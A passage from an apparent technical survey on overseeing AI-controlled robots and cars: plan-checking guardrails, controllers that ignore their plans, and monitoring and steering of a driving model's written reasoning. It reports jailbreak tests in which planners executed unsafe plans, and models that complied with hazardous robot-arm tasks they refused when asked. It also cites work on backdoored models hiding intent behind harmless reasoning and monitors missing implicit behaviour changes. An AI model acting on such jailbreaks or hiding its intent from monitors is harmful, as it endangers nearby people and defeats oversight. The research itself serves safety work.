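where $r$ is true while the robot is in the room. All three formulas are reasonable readings of an instruction to keep away from people in the storeroom. A language model that translates such an instruction has to pick one, and the checker will enforce its choice exactly, even if the person who wrote the rule meant another.

Translating a rule several times can reduce translation errors. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, describes a planner called SELP that takes a vote among several candidate formulas and then restricts its output to plans that satisfy the winning formula. Voting removes occasional errors, but it doesn't help if the model misreads the rule the same way every time.

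### Changing the plan

RoboGuard's second stage builds a plan that satisfies every constraint while staying as close as possible to the user's request. The safety filters on robot arms adjust velocities in the same way. In the storeroom example, the robot could still drive along the corridor and wait outside.

The smallest change to a plan isn't always a safe one. Suppose a robot plans to open a gas valve, light the burner and heat a pan, and a constraint forbids flames because a curtain hangs too close. If the checker removes only the lighting step, the robot opens the valve and fills the kitchen with gas. A second constraint prevents this:

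$$\mathbf{G}\,(o \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,l)$$

Here $o$ means that the robot opens the valve and $l$ means that it lights the burner. With both constraints in force, the valve has to stay shut. A check that looked at each action separately would struggle with this rule, because whether opening the valve is dangerous depends on what comes next. But a person or a model has to think of the second constraint, whereas rejecting the whole plan would have been safe without it.

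Another option is to send the plan back with an explanation. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) describes a system that checks a language model's plan for contradictions with a formal specification before computing any motion. Replanning worked better when the planner received informative diagnostics. Returning the plan keeps the steps coherent because the planner rewrites the whole plan, but it also gives a planner with bad aims another chance to find a plan the checker will accept.

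*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, a system with two checks. SafeGate first decides whether to authorise the user's command. If it does, it then checks each sequence of planned actions against invariants, which are conditions that must remain true throughout the task. The researchers based SafeGate's rules on two international safety standards, ISO 13482 and ISO 12100, and tested the system on 230 written tasks, in 30 simulated household scenarios and on a physical robot. Refusing a command at the first check avoids unnecessary planning, and the second check can catch a harmful plan for a harmless request.

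### What RoboGuard prevented

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a physical robot, using adversarial instructions meant to make the planner harm people, block exits or misbehave in other ways. According to the 2026 version of *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, the robot executed more than 92% of the unsafe plans without the guardrail and fewer than 3% with it. The guardrail did not reduce performance on safe plans, and it remained effective against attacks adapted to it.

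These results are for a hostile user, so they don't measure the rate of accidents in ordinary use. A failure rate just under 3% is still too high when such a user can keep trying, since a hundred independent attempts could produce two or three successes. The repeated vetoes would at least be easy for an operator to notice.

The 92% baseline may also be out of date, because newer planners resist such instructions better. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark that measures this resistance. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports resistance of 82% for the planner Gemini Robotics ER 2 and 99.5% for the newer Gemini 4 Argon. Google did not identify the second figure as a score on that benchmark. If a planner refuses nearly all such instructions, a guardrail can prevent far fewer unsafe plans than it did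 in 2025.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe RoboGuard as resource-efficient. Its language model presumably uses more computation than any other part, since the logical check on a short plan is quick. The constraints depend on the rules and the map, so a designer could have the model prepare them before a plan arrives and update them only when the map changes.

### How well models judge danger

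RoboGuard's first stage depends on a language model that can recognise hazards. Google DeepMind has tested this ability in a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark, which contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions based on images of real scenes and on hospital injury reports. The highest alignment rate on this benchmark was 84.3%.

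In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) introduced a second version that separates several skills. They tested the leading models of September 2025.

| What the model had to judge | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The most likely type of injury | text | 92.3% correct, average of three large models |
| Whether the injury would be severe | text | 88.7% correct, average of the same three |
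| How a proposed action would change the risk | text | 74% correct at best |
| How severe an injury would be after the action | text | 66% correct at best |
| Which objects the robot could handle within its stated limits | image | limits violated in 38.6% of cases at best |

The task in the third row is closest to what a plan gate does. A model had to decide whether an action would eliminate the risk, reduce it, increase it or leave it unchanged. The 74% score may understate how useful the models would be as gates, because confusing "eliminate" with "reduce" counted as an error even though a gate would approve the action in either case. It may also overstate their usefulness, because only 41 of the 319 scenarios contained an action that increased the risk, and a model that missed all 41 could still have scored 87%. The share of those 41 that a model caught would be a more useful measure for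 a gate.

Models also recognised risks less accurately when a scenario was presented as video instead of text. Accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. RoboGuard's protected model reads a labelled map, which is closer to the easier text test. The harder step, turning camera images into labels, happens earlier, and any mistakes in the labels carry through to the guardrail.

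Newer models do much better at following stated limits. Hansen and Xu (2026) report large gains on Google's own safety tests in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, and Utomo (2026) lists the scores in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software vendor's blog post. Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored 97.9% for following safety instructions, while its predecessor, released in April 2026, scored 47.2%. For detecting people within a metre, the scores were 93.0% and 51.1%. At 93%, the model still errs in about one case in fourteen, which is too often if nothing else protects the people nearby.

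### Asking about a plan and acting on it

A model that recognises a hazard in a question may still cause the same hazard when it controls a robot. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot arm and was told to put harmful objects where a child or a pet would find them, such as in a toy basket. The model complied, although it refused when asked about the same instructions in separate calls. Each condition included only 15 hazardous decisions, so even a perfect score would have a 95% interval of 80% to 100%.

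A larger test produced similar results. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark that gave five hazardous tasks to three AI models controlling real robot arms. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. This low refusal rate seems inconsistent with the high resistance figures that Google reports, though the tests involved different models and requests.

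A separate gate helps if the planner would recognise a danger when asked about it but doesn't check for it while planning. It helps less if the planner has misunderstood the scene. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when they read about a situation, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in it. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the rate in a real home should be lower. A gate would catch the knife only if the map correctly identified both the knife and the toddler.

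Google now also tests models as overseers. Google DeepMind's *Evals* describes ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planner refuses tasks that violate the robot's limits, triggers protective stops, keeps infeasible tasks from reaching the VLA, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The planner is supposed to guard the controller, but it would still need a separate check on itself, which this arrangement doesn't include.

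An overseer that can ask for help also needs a rule for what the answer can change. *LEASH* (2026) describes a system with a shared safety policy and gates on the task, each action and irreversible steps. When its planner asked for permission during tests, the researchers always gave it, but this did not override any gate. That is a sensible default for a household robot, since the person giving permission may not have noticed the hazard or may have caused it.

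### Time and meaning

Checking a plan before the robot executes it leaves time for this kind of judgement because the robot usually hasn't started moving. If the check rejects a plan to fetch a knife, the robot can stay where it is without an emergency manoeuvre, unless it is already flying or walking.

Language models are much less suited to last-second interventions. Jindal and colleagues asked models to find the last moment in a video at which a humanoid robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a hand moving at 1 m/s to travel 75 centimetres. Half a minute earlier, the same model might easily have recognised that the plan was bad.

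A plan names the object, the destination and the order of the steps, so a rule about medicine and children can apply to it directly. Brunke and colleagues' filter enforces some such rules during motion, but it corrects one movement at a time and doesn't account for later steps.

### What the gate takes for granted

The check on the storeroom plan used the map from before the robot set off. If the drive takes ten seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s can cover 16 metres and be in the storeroom when the robot arrives. RoboGuard reduces this problem by running in the robot's control loop and reasoning repeatedly over the current map, so it can apply a constraint that didn't exist at the start. It still can't react to anything the sensors haven't yet added to the map.

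The rules must also cover the hazard. If nobody has written a rule about hot oil and the protected model doesn't derive one from a general ban on harming people, a plan to carry a full pan past a child will satisfy every formula. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a system that learns from such omissions. A critic reviews completed runs, turns unsafe or inefficient behaviour into new temporal-logic constraints and removes rules that trigger too often. This process can add a rule only after something has gone wrong. Removing rules that trigger often is risky, because the planner may keep proposing something dangerous. Before deleting a rule, designers would need to know how many of its vetoes were false alarms.

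Finally, a plan gate depends on the controller carrying out the approved plan. The checker treats "Go into the storeroom" as one step, but the controller takes several seconds to carry it out, and the formula doesn't specify the speed, the route or what the arm does on the way. Google's tests give a rough idea of how much the executor matters. According to Utomo, Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored 74.0% when a human operator carried out its instructions by remote control and 60.0% when a real VLA did. A person can fill in what an instruction leaves out, and a VLA may fail to carry out even a clear one. Some controllers ignore parts of their plan, and a gate that checks only the plan wouldn't detect this.

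## A robot arm whose controller ignored the planner's waypoints

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a simulated robot arm's controller depends on a plan made of waypoints. The researchers erased the target position from every waypoint, and the arm completed as many tasks as before. A gate that corrected those targets, as RoboGuard corrects plans, would have had almost no effect on where the arm went.

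### A planner that writes waypoints

Xie and colleagues adapted the VLA π0.5 so that one part of it plans and another part acts:

1. The planner, a vision-language model, receives the camera images, the instruction and the arm's current position. It writes up to seven waypoints. Each contains a target position, a gripper setting (open or closed) and the number of control steps the arm should take to get there.
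2. The controller, a much smaller network, takes one waypoint at a time. It starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a chunk of 32 actions.
3. The arm carries out as many of those actions as the waypoint specifies. The controller then starts on the next waypoint from the arm's measured position.

The controller also has direct access to the planner's internal representation of the images and the instruction, so it can compute its actions without using the waypoint.

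Xie and colleagues built this baseline for their experiment, and it differs from the original model. In *π0.5* (2025), the planning part writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and the controller receives the images and the subtask but not the overall instruction. The controller therefore can't bypass the plan by following the overall instruction, but it could still do so by relying on the images.

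The first version of the planner wrote its waypoints one number at a time. On a physical two-armed robot, each plan took 1,094 milliseconds on average to produce but gave the arms only about half a second of movement, so they stood still 71% of the time. A revised planner, which writes a whole waypoint in each pass through the language model, took 125 milliseconds, and the arms moved 66% of the time.

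A faster planner also leaves more time for oversight. With the revised planner, each cycle of computing and moving takes about 0.8 seconds. If a gate added a one-second check to every cycle, the arms would move only about 28% of the time, roughly as little as with the slow planner.

### Sensitivity and utility

Xie and colleagues used two measures of how much the controller depends on the plan. Sensitivity is the change in the actions when someone alters a waypoint, compared with the change when the controller starts from different random numbers:

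$$S = \frac{\operatorname{median}\,\lVert a(q+\delta,\epsilon) - a(q,\epsilon)\rVert}{\operatorname{median}\,\lVert a(q,\epsilon') - a(q,\epsilon)\rVert}$$

Here $a(q,\epsilon)$ is the series of actions the controller produces for target $q$ and random numbers $\epsilon$. The change to the target is $\delta$, and $\epsilon'$ is a fresh set of random numbers. The images, the instruction and the arm's position stay the same. At 100%, changing the target alters the actions as much as drawing new random numbers does.

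Utility is the success lost when the targets disappear:

$$U = \mathrm{SR}(P) - \mathrm{SR}(\tilde P)$$

$\mathrm{SR}$ is the success rate, $P$ is the intact plan, and $\tilde P$ is the same plan with every target replaced by the arm's current position. An erased waypoint is therefore an instruction to stay in place, with its original gripper setting and duration.

On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks, the controller made almost no use of the target, which specifies where a movement should end. Erasing it changed the actions only 0.6% as much as new random numbers did, and the success rate over 500 episodes was 91.0% with or without the targets. The controller made some use of how long each movement should last, since adding four steps to a waypoint's duration changed the actions 19% as much as new random numbers did. The figure was 281% for a different camera image and 158%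 for a different instruction.

Each measure makes up for a weakness in the other. Sensitivity covers single stretches of motion, so it could miss small changes that add up over a long task. Utility covers the whole task, but it can be zero just because the task is easy to complete without a plan.

### Why training allowed the shortcut

The controller learned by imitating demonstrations. Training rewarded it for producing the right actions, whichever inputs it used. If the demonstrations show only one target for a given scene and instruction, the controller can learn to infer the target from those two inputs, and the waypoint adds almost no information.

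Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe the same problem for spoken or written instructions. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. Then

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share once the image is known, and the right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains at that point. If every picture of a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", the right side is close to zero, so the left side is too. *APT* (2026) adds that if the right side is at most a small number $\epsilon$, a model that never uses the instruction can come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible training loss. Training tends to favour such a model because it is simpler. The inequality also holds for waypoints, with the target in place of $\ell$ and everything else the controller receives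 in place of $v$.

LIBERO-Long makes this shortcut easy. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 with no instruction, and it still completed 71.6% of LIBERO-Long episodes. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks start from the same scene, it completed 10.2%. The zero utility that Xie and colleagues found therefore partly reflects the tasks they used. They report no erasure test on LIBERO-Goal, but their controller could also read the instruction there, so it might not have needed the targets on that set either.

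Fang and colleagues also put π0.5 in familiar scenes and gave it feasible instructions that its training there had not covered. It completed the requested task in 13.2% of episodes and the task it had been trained on there in 60.9%. Suppose a planner correctly decides to put medicine on a high shelf, but the controller's training demonstrations always put it in a low drawer. A plan check would approve the shelf, but a controller that behaved like π0.5 might still use the drawer.

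### Giving the plan some influence

Xie and colleagues first tried feeding the target directly into every layer of the controller, as a displacement from the arm's current position. The controller then relied too much on the target. In a demonstration, the displacement is roughly the sum of the movements the controller is learning to produce, so the controller could fit the training data by dividing the displacement into steps while making little use of the cameras. Its success rate fell to 15%, and every failure was a timeout.

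Their fix, normalized goal modulation, keeps the direct route but limits it. The target has its full effect early in the refinement of the random numbers, when the movement's general direction takes shape, and no effect in the last part, when the images guide the final corrections. During training, the researchers also added random errors to the target so that the controller had to check it against the images, and they withheld the target entirely in 15% of cases.

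| How the controller receives the target | Sensitivity to erasure | Response to a new camera image, relative to the first row | Success with intact plan | Success lost after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary input | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0 points |
| Directly in every layer, without limits | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 points |
| Normalized goal modulation | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

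The second row comes from a system with the slower planner, but the difference in success is far too large for that to explain.

The 7.4-point loss is good evidence that the repaired controller uses the plan. But the arm still completed 88.8% of episodes with every waypoint set to its current position. This is partly deliberate, since the controller was trained to work without a target. That training makes the robot more reliable when the planner fails, but blanking the plan would not stop the arm, so a veto would also have to halt the controller.

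The evidence comes from one system. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once and ran the erasure tests only in simulation. On the physical robot, the arms completed 51 of 60 trials with the repair and 46 of 60 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Other controllers do follow their plans

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes out its reasoning before each chunk of actions. Instructions that named the wrong object lowered the model's success rate on LIBERO-Goal. Replacing its reasoning with the text it would have written under the correct instruction recovered 47.8 percentage points, but the success rate was still 38.0 points below normal. The reasoning clearly influenced the actions, but the wrong instruction probably did too.

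Two controllers can fail for different reasons even with the same planner. In *HAMSTER* (2025), the planner draws a path on the camera image for the controller to follow. With a controller called RVT2, 72% of the analysed failures came from not following the path, and the rest from poor execution, such as a bad grasp. With another, 3D Diffuser Actor, only 10% came from not following the path. The researchers suspect that RVT2 had trouble reading the path because it first converts the image to other viewpoints. A controller that appears to ignore a plan may therefore sometimes be misreading it.

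### Checking whether the actions match the plan

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a model that writes a short plan before each stretch of movement. When they trained and tested it on the same ten long tasks, its written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the actions. In one example, the plan is to pick up a can of soup, but the arm takes the cream cheese. A check of the written plan would correctly approve it but would not catch the arm's mistake.

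Their remedy, SEAL, checks the predicted result of the actions before the arm moves:

1. The model writes the next step of the plan.
2. It generates ten possible sequences of actions for that step.
3. A simulator runs each sequence to predict the result.
4. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, compares pictures of the result with the written step and decides whether they match.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

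The table gives average success rates for the model trained on the largest of three datasets, with 50 trials per task.

| Test | Without SEAL | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described in other words | 81% | 91% |
| Extra or replaced objects in the scene | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar skills | 38% | 53% |

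SEAL can only choose among sequences the model proposes. With the smallest dataset, success on new combinations was 18% without SEAL and 16% with it, presumably because few of the proposed sequences were good.

Wu and colleagues report an average computing time of 347 milliseconds per step with ten candidates, compared with 147 milliseconds with one. These averages obscure the longer wait for GPT-4o, which takes 7 to 10 seconds per query. A sequence has to pass before the arm can execute it. The simulation can pause during the query, but a physical arm would probably stand still for several seconds before each part of the task. That might be acceptable for tidying a shelf but not for catching a falling glass.

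The simulator is a bigger obstacle. Wu and colleagues tested SEAL in simulation and predicted the results with copies of the same simulator, so the predictions were about as accurate as they could be. They suggest that a physical robot could use a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings. If that copy didn't reproduce how a wet glass slips, SEAL could approve a grasp that drops the glass.

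GPT-4o also made mistakes, mainly about whether the gripper was touching an object and about objects hidden behind others. Its input covered only the start of the task and the predicted end of the sequence, so a sequence that swept the arm past someone's face could have passed. Because SEAL doesn't evaluate the plan, it would help the robot carry out a harmful plan more reliably, so the plan needs a separate check.

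### Why a robot departs from its plan

A controller may act on the plan but lack the skill to carry it out. In *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a robot misses the bowl it is supposed to pick up and then moves its empty gripper to the plate. Better training can help, and so can choosing among several attempts, as SEAL does.

A controller that ignores the plan needs a different remedy. It may move skilfully, but its actions come from the scene or from habit, as in the baseline that Xie and colleagues built. More training on the same demonstrations could strengthen the habit. Engineers would have to change the controller's inputs, or train it on examples where the same scene requires different actions under different plans.

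A faulty sensor or a hostile input can also change the controller's actions while the plan stays the same. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes camera images and readings of the robot's own position as possible routes for an attack. Checking the plan would not reveal the problem, so the overseer needs to check the motion with separate sensors.

The result alone often doesn't show why the arm failed. The arm that took the cream cheese may have aimed badly at the soup, or it may have learned to take cream cheese in that scene. To find out, engineers can put the arm back in the same position and change only the plan. The arm lacks skill if it turns towards each new target but keeps missing, and it is ignoring the plan if it takes the cream cheese every time. If the error disappears when they rerun the controller with clean sensor data, interference is a more likely cause.

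### What to measure before trusting a plan veto

The baseline controller made almost no use of its targets, yet it averaged 95.85% success across four sets of simulated tasks, one point below the published result for π0.5. Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, point out that success rates don't show whether a robot's stated subtasks match its actions, and that no established measure does.

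A match between the plan and the actions is also not enough to show that the controller follows the plan. A controller that bypasses the plan can still match it almost every time, because both respond to the same scene. The actions stop matching when a gate changes the plan, which is when the overseer most needs the controller to follow it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), which deals mainly with driving, sets a stricter standard. Changing the plan must change the action to fit, and the scene must not be able to restore the original action by another route.

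Engineers should therefore test the controller with the kind of corrections the gate would make. They could put the arm in a scene where it has always placed the cup on the left plate, change the target to the right plate, and count how often the cup ends up on the left. Erasing the target is a weaker test, because it doesn't show whether the arm would go to a different target when told to. Even if the arm follows the correction in all of 300 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

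Engineers also need to withdraw the plan in the middle of a movement and measure how long the arm takes to stop and how far it travels. For plans that the gate approves, they need to measure how often the actions still go wrong, broken down by cause. The tests should include the physical robot and unfamiliar scenes. Engineers should repeat them whenever they retrain the controller, because retraining can create a new shortcut without lowering the success rate.

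## Alpamayo: monitoring the written reasoning of a driving model

Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and then produces a path. An overseer can read that explanation and, in principle, correct it before the car acts. This can prevent a crash only if the explanation is correct, it influences the path, and the correction comes in time. Researchers found failures of all three kinds in 2026, and each needs a different remedy.

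### How Alpamayo produces text and a path

The model's documentation, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), describes a planner and a controller inside one VLA. The planner, a vision-language model with 8.2 billion parameters, takes in images from four cameras, the car's recent motion and any instructions. It then writes what NVIDIA calls a chain of causation, which links a driving decision to its cause. A typical example is slowing down because the light ahead is red. The controller, with 2.3 billion parameters, then generates a path of 64 positions covering the next 6.4 seconds.

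NVIDIA designed these explanations to be specific. Its training examples use a fixed list of driving decisions, such as yielding or changing lanes, and mention only causes that were visible at the time. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the previous model, lists safety checks during driving among the benefits of written reasoning. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* points out that readable explanations could also help after a crash, when regulators and courts want to know why the car acted as it did.

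But Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *VLADriveBench* that the controller has access to the planner's internal representation of the images as well as the text. The controller could therefore ignore the explanation, much as Xie and colleagues' robot arm ignored its waypoints.

### From language models to cars

The idea of monitoring a model's reasoning comes from work on language models. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued that when a model reasons in human language, overseers have a chance to spot an intention to misbehave. They called this chance fragile because further training could make the written reasoning less informative.

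Two newer studies, summarised in *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), support that caution. Duzan and Cooper Stickland found that monitors detect a change in behaviour far less reliably when its cause is implicit than when the model has explicit instructions. Severi and colleagues showed that a model with a hidden backdoor can act on it while writing harmless-looking reasoning. They suggest checking whether the reasoning matches the final answer.

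With a car, the more immediate worry is an honest mistake, such as braking for a vehicle that isn't there. An overseer can look for such mistakes by comparing the model's written reasoning with the camera images, and can also check whether the path matches that reasoning.

### How often the reasoning is wrong

Yu and colleagues checked 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations by hand. They called an explanation reliable if it described the scene accurately, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave a reason that supported it. Fifty failed, 43 of them because they misdescribed the scene. Sixty-one of the 75 explanations for keeping in lane were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 for changing lanes. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the error rate in ordinary driving may be lower.

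Other driving models also struggle to identify causes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and Kodate, 2026) tested 13 models on which parts of a scene mattered and why, and four scored below chance.

### How TRUST corrects the text

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines two properties that written reasoning needs before an overseer can use it to make a robot safer. Correctability is how well an overseer can detect and improve bad reasoning while the model is writing it. Actionability is how much a correction changes the model's behaviour in the intended direction.

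Their monitor, TRUST, is a separate network that works on the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

1. TRUST receives the same camera images as Alpamayo, together with the text so far.
2. It estimates the probability that the finished text will be correct.
3. If the estimate is above a threshold, Alpamayo continues as usual.
4. If the estimate is below the threshold, TRUST scores the ten most likely next tokens and favours those that should lead to a correct text.
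5. Alpamayo's controller generates a path from the finished text and the images.

To train TRUST, the researchers had Alpamayo write six explanations for each scene and kept the scenes where the explanations contradicted each other. A vision-language model then judged which ones were correct. An explanation could be wrong because it misdescribed the scene or proposed the wrong action.

The steering in step 4 follows the formula

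$$p_{\text{new}}(w) \propto p(w)\,e^{\beta\,(g(w)-\bar g)}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability that Alpamayo assigns to token $w$, and $g(w)$ is TRUST's estimate, in log-odds, that the text will be correct if $w$ comes next. The average of $g$ over the ten candidates is $\bar g$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering, which is 15 for driving. Suppose Alpamayo assigns two tokens the same probability, and TRUST estimates a 55% chance of a correct text after the first and 50% after the second. The log-odds differ by 0.2, so the first token becomes $e^{3}$, or about 20, times as likely as the second. Even a small error in TRUST's estimates can therefore change what Alpamayo writes. Karnik and colleagues warn that strong steering could also produce texts unlike those used to train TRUST.

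On 730 explanations from new scenes, TRUST agreed with the judge 88.9% of the time. A monitor that approved everything would have agreed with it 75.9% of the time, the share of explanations that were correct. TRUST caught 86.4% of the incorrect explanations and flagged 10.3% of the correct ones, so about a quarter of its alarms were false.

Steering raised the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0%. It corrected 76.1% of the incorrect texts and made 5.6% of the correct ones incorrect. As a comparison, the researchers had Alpamayo write four complete texts and used TRUST only to pick the best. This took about as long but reached only 85.9%, because sometimes all four texts were wrong.

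These scores depend on the judge's standards, which TRUST learned to predict. A different model judged 100 of the scenes, and by its scores correctness rose from 67.8% to 79.5%. The improvement was similar in size, but more errors remained.

### What the corrections did to the driving

Karnik and colleagues then ran Alpamayo in a simulator on 888 clips reconstructed from real drives. They classed 300 of these clips as hard because the car without TRUST had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded route. TRUST reduced collisions on the hard clips by 30.4%. The table gives the published percentages converted into numbers of clips.

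| Clips | Collisions without TRUST | Collisions with TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| Hard subset (300) | 46 | 32 |
| All others (588) | 98 | 104 |
| Total (888) | 144 | 136 |

The reduction in collisions on the hard clips is statistically significant, but the overall reduction of 5.6% is not. Collisions rose slightly on the other clips, possibly by chance. Selecting clips where the car did badly can make any second attempt look better, but that probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since choosing the best of four texts left collisions on the same clips unchanged.

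In one example, a correction worked as intended. Alpamayo was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow but wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers replaced this reasoning with text about the arrow, the planned path slowed towards a stop, and its average distance from the recorded path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

TRUST also made the car more cautious in general. On the hard clips, the number of statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total reduction in speed after them nearly tripled. This is good evidence that the text affects the driving. However, some collisions may have disappeared simply because the car slowed down more often, whether or not each reason for braking was correct. Adding the same number of braking statements at random would help to separate the effect of slowing down more often from the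 effect of braking for the right reasons.

### Correct reasoning that changes nothing

Karnik and colleagues also applied TRUST to DeepThinkVLA, the robot-arm model that writes its reasoning before each action chunk. The model's statements about whether the gripper was holding an object went from 69.3% to 90.2% correct, and its choices of what to do next went from 68.8% to 85.9%. But task success barely changed over 1,509 simulated episodes, going from 78.9% to 78.3%, because steering fixed 68 episodes that had failed and caused 77 that had succeeded to fail.

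The gripper often did not do what the text described. When DeepThinkVLA wrote that it would grasp or release an object, the fingers moved the right way in 9.0% of cases and the wrong way in 14.9%. In the rest, they moved no more than 2 millimetres. Some of these cases may be harmless, since a gripper that already holds an object can barely close further. But when the model wrote that it would release an object, the fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened.

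The researchers then replaced the text in 100 episodes. The arm succeeded in 86% with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text at all. With so few episodes, differences of several points could be due to chance, but correct text had no clear advantage.

Replacement text did help DeepThinkVLA in Trinh and colleagues' test, but the instruction named the wrong object, so only the replacement text identified the right one. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place, so the arm could follow that instead. An overseer who corrects only the reasoning may therefore have little influence if the instruction and the images still indicate the original action.

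### Replacing a car's reasoning

VLADriveBench tests actionability in driving models by replacing their written reasoning and changing nothing else. As a control, Nguyen and colleagues put each model's own text back through the same procedure, and the path did not change at all.

Researchers gave Alpamayo 1.5 text about a stopped car ahead on an empty road in the CARLA simulator. After 5.9 seconds, the simulated vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less than usual. Text about a pedestrian also slowed it, and in tests of single plans, text telling it to accelerate lengthened the planned path. Alpamayo's controller therefore responds to what the text means.

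ORION, another driving model, responded differently to text. One explanation shortened its planned path by an average of 0.44 metres, and the same words in random order had almost the same effect. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 metres. An overseer who corrected ORION's reasoning could not predict how the car would respond.

Someone who only compared text with behaviour would still have found ORION more trustworthy, because its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed usually matched its driving more closely than Alpamayo's did. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the closer match to the text and the path both responding to the same images.

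If a car follows its written reasoning, an error in that reasoning can make it crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed a real obstacle in Alpamayo's way and gave it text stating that the road was clear. When Alpamayo wrote its own text, the car had stopped for every obstacle. With the false text, it crashed in all four trials with a pedestrian near the kerb and in three of four with a pedestrian in the middle of the lane, but it always stopped for a stationary car. An overseer able to rewrite the reasoning could therefore cause a crash as well as prevent one, which is a good reason to keep a separate check on the path, like the one Waymo describes.

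CARLA's images look unlike the real footage that Alpamayo learned from, so the model may have relied on text more than it would on a road. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 349 real driving events. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path 14% to 19% as much as blanking out the cameras did. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, though, and the most effective text change still moved the end of the path by about 2 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane. Deleting the text had barely more effect than rewording it. Alpamayo apparently gets most of what it needs from the images, but misleading text can still change its path substantially.

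### Checking the path against the text

A monitor can also leave the text alone and raise an alarm when the path doesn't match it. Of the 100 reliable explanations in Yu and colleagues' set, 26 didn't match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, although most mismatches were harmless.

Bends in the road make it hard to judge whether a path matches the text. Manalu and colleagues compared the direction in Alpamayo 1.5's text with the side on which its path ended, and the two agreed in only 71 of 155 scenes. That is no better than chance, but their method does not appear to correct for bends. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the written plan was to move slightly left, and the car did move left relative to its lane, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right because the whole lane curved that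 way.

Yu and colleagues therefore gave their monitors the path's position relative to the lane, taken from a detailed map. The table shows how well different models then judged the 100 pairs, and how well a simple program did by matching phrases to movements without the map.

| Judge | Typical time per check | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-matching program | 0.002 s | 9 | 13 |
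| Jev 1.14 | 0.10 s | 23 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 s | 21 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.5 s | 23 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | no figure | 21 | 4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate overall, but Yu and colleagues could not time it because they ran it in batches. Jev 1.14 is fast because it returns a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. But it raised an alarm on 30% of the matching pairs, which would be far too often if each alarm made the car brake.

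With Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. The researchers tested all of this on recorded plans, so the effect of acting on the alarms is still unknown.

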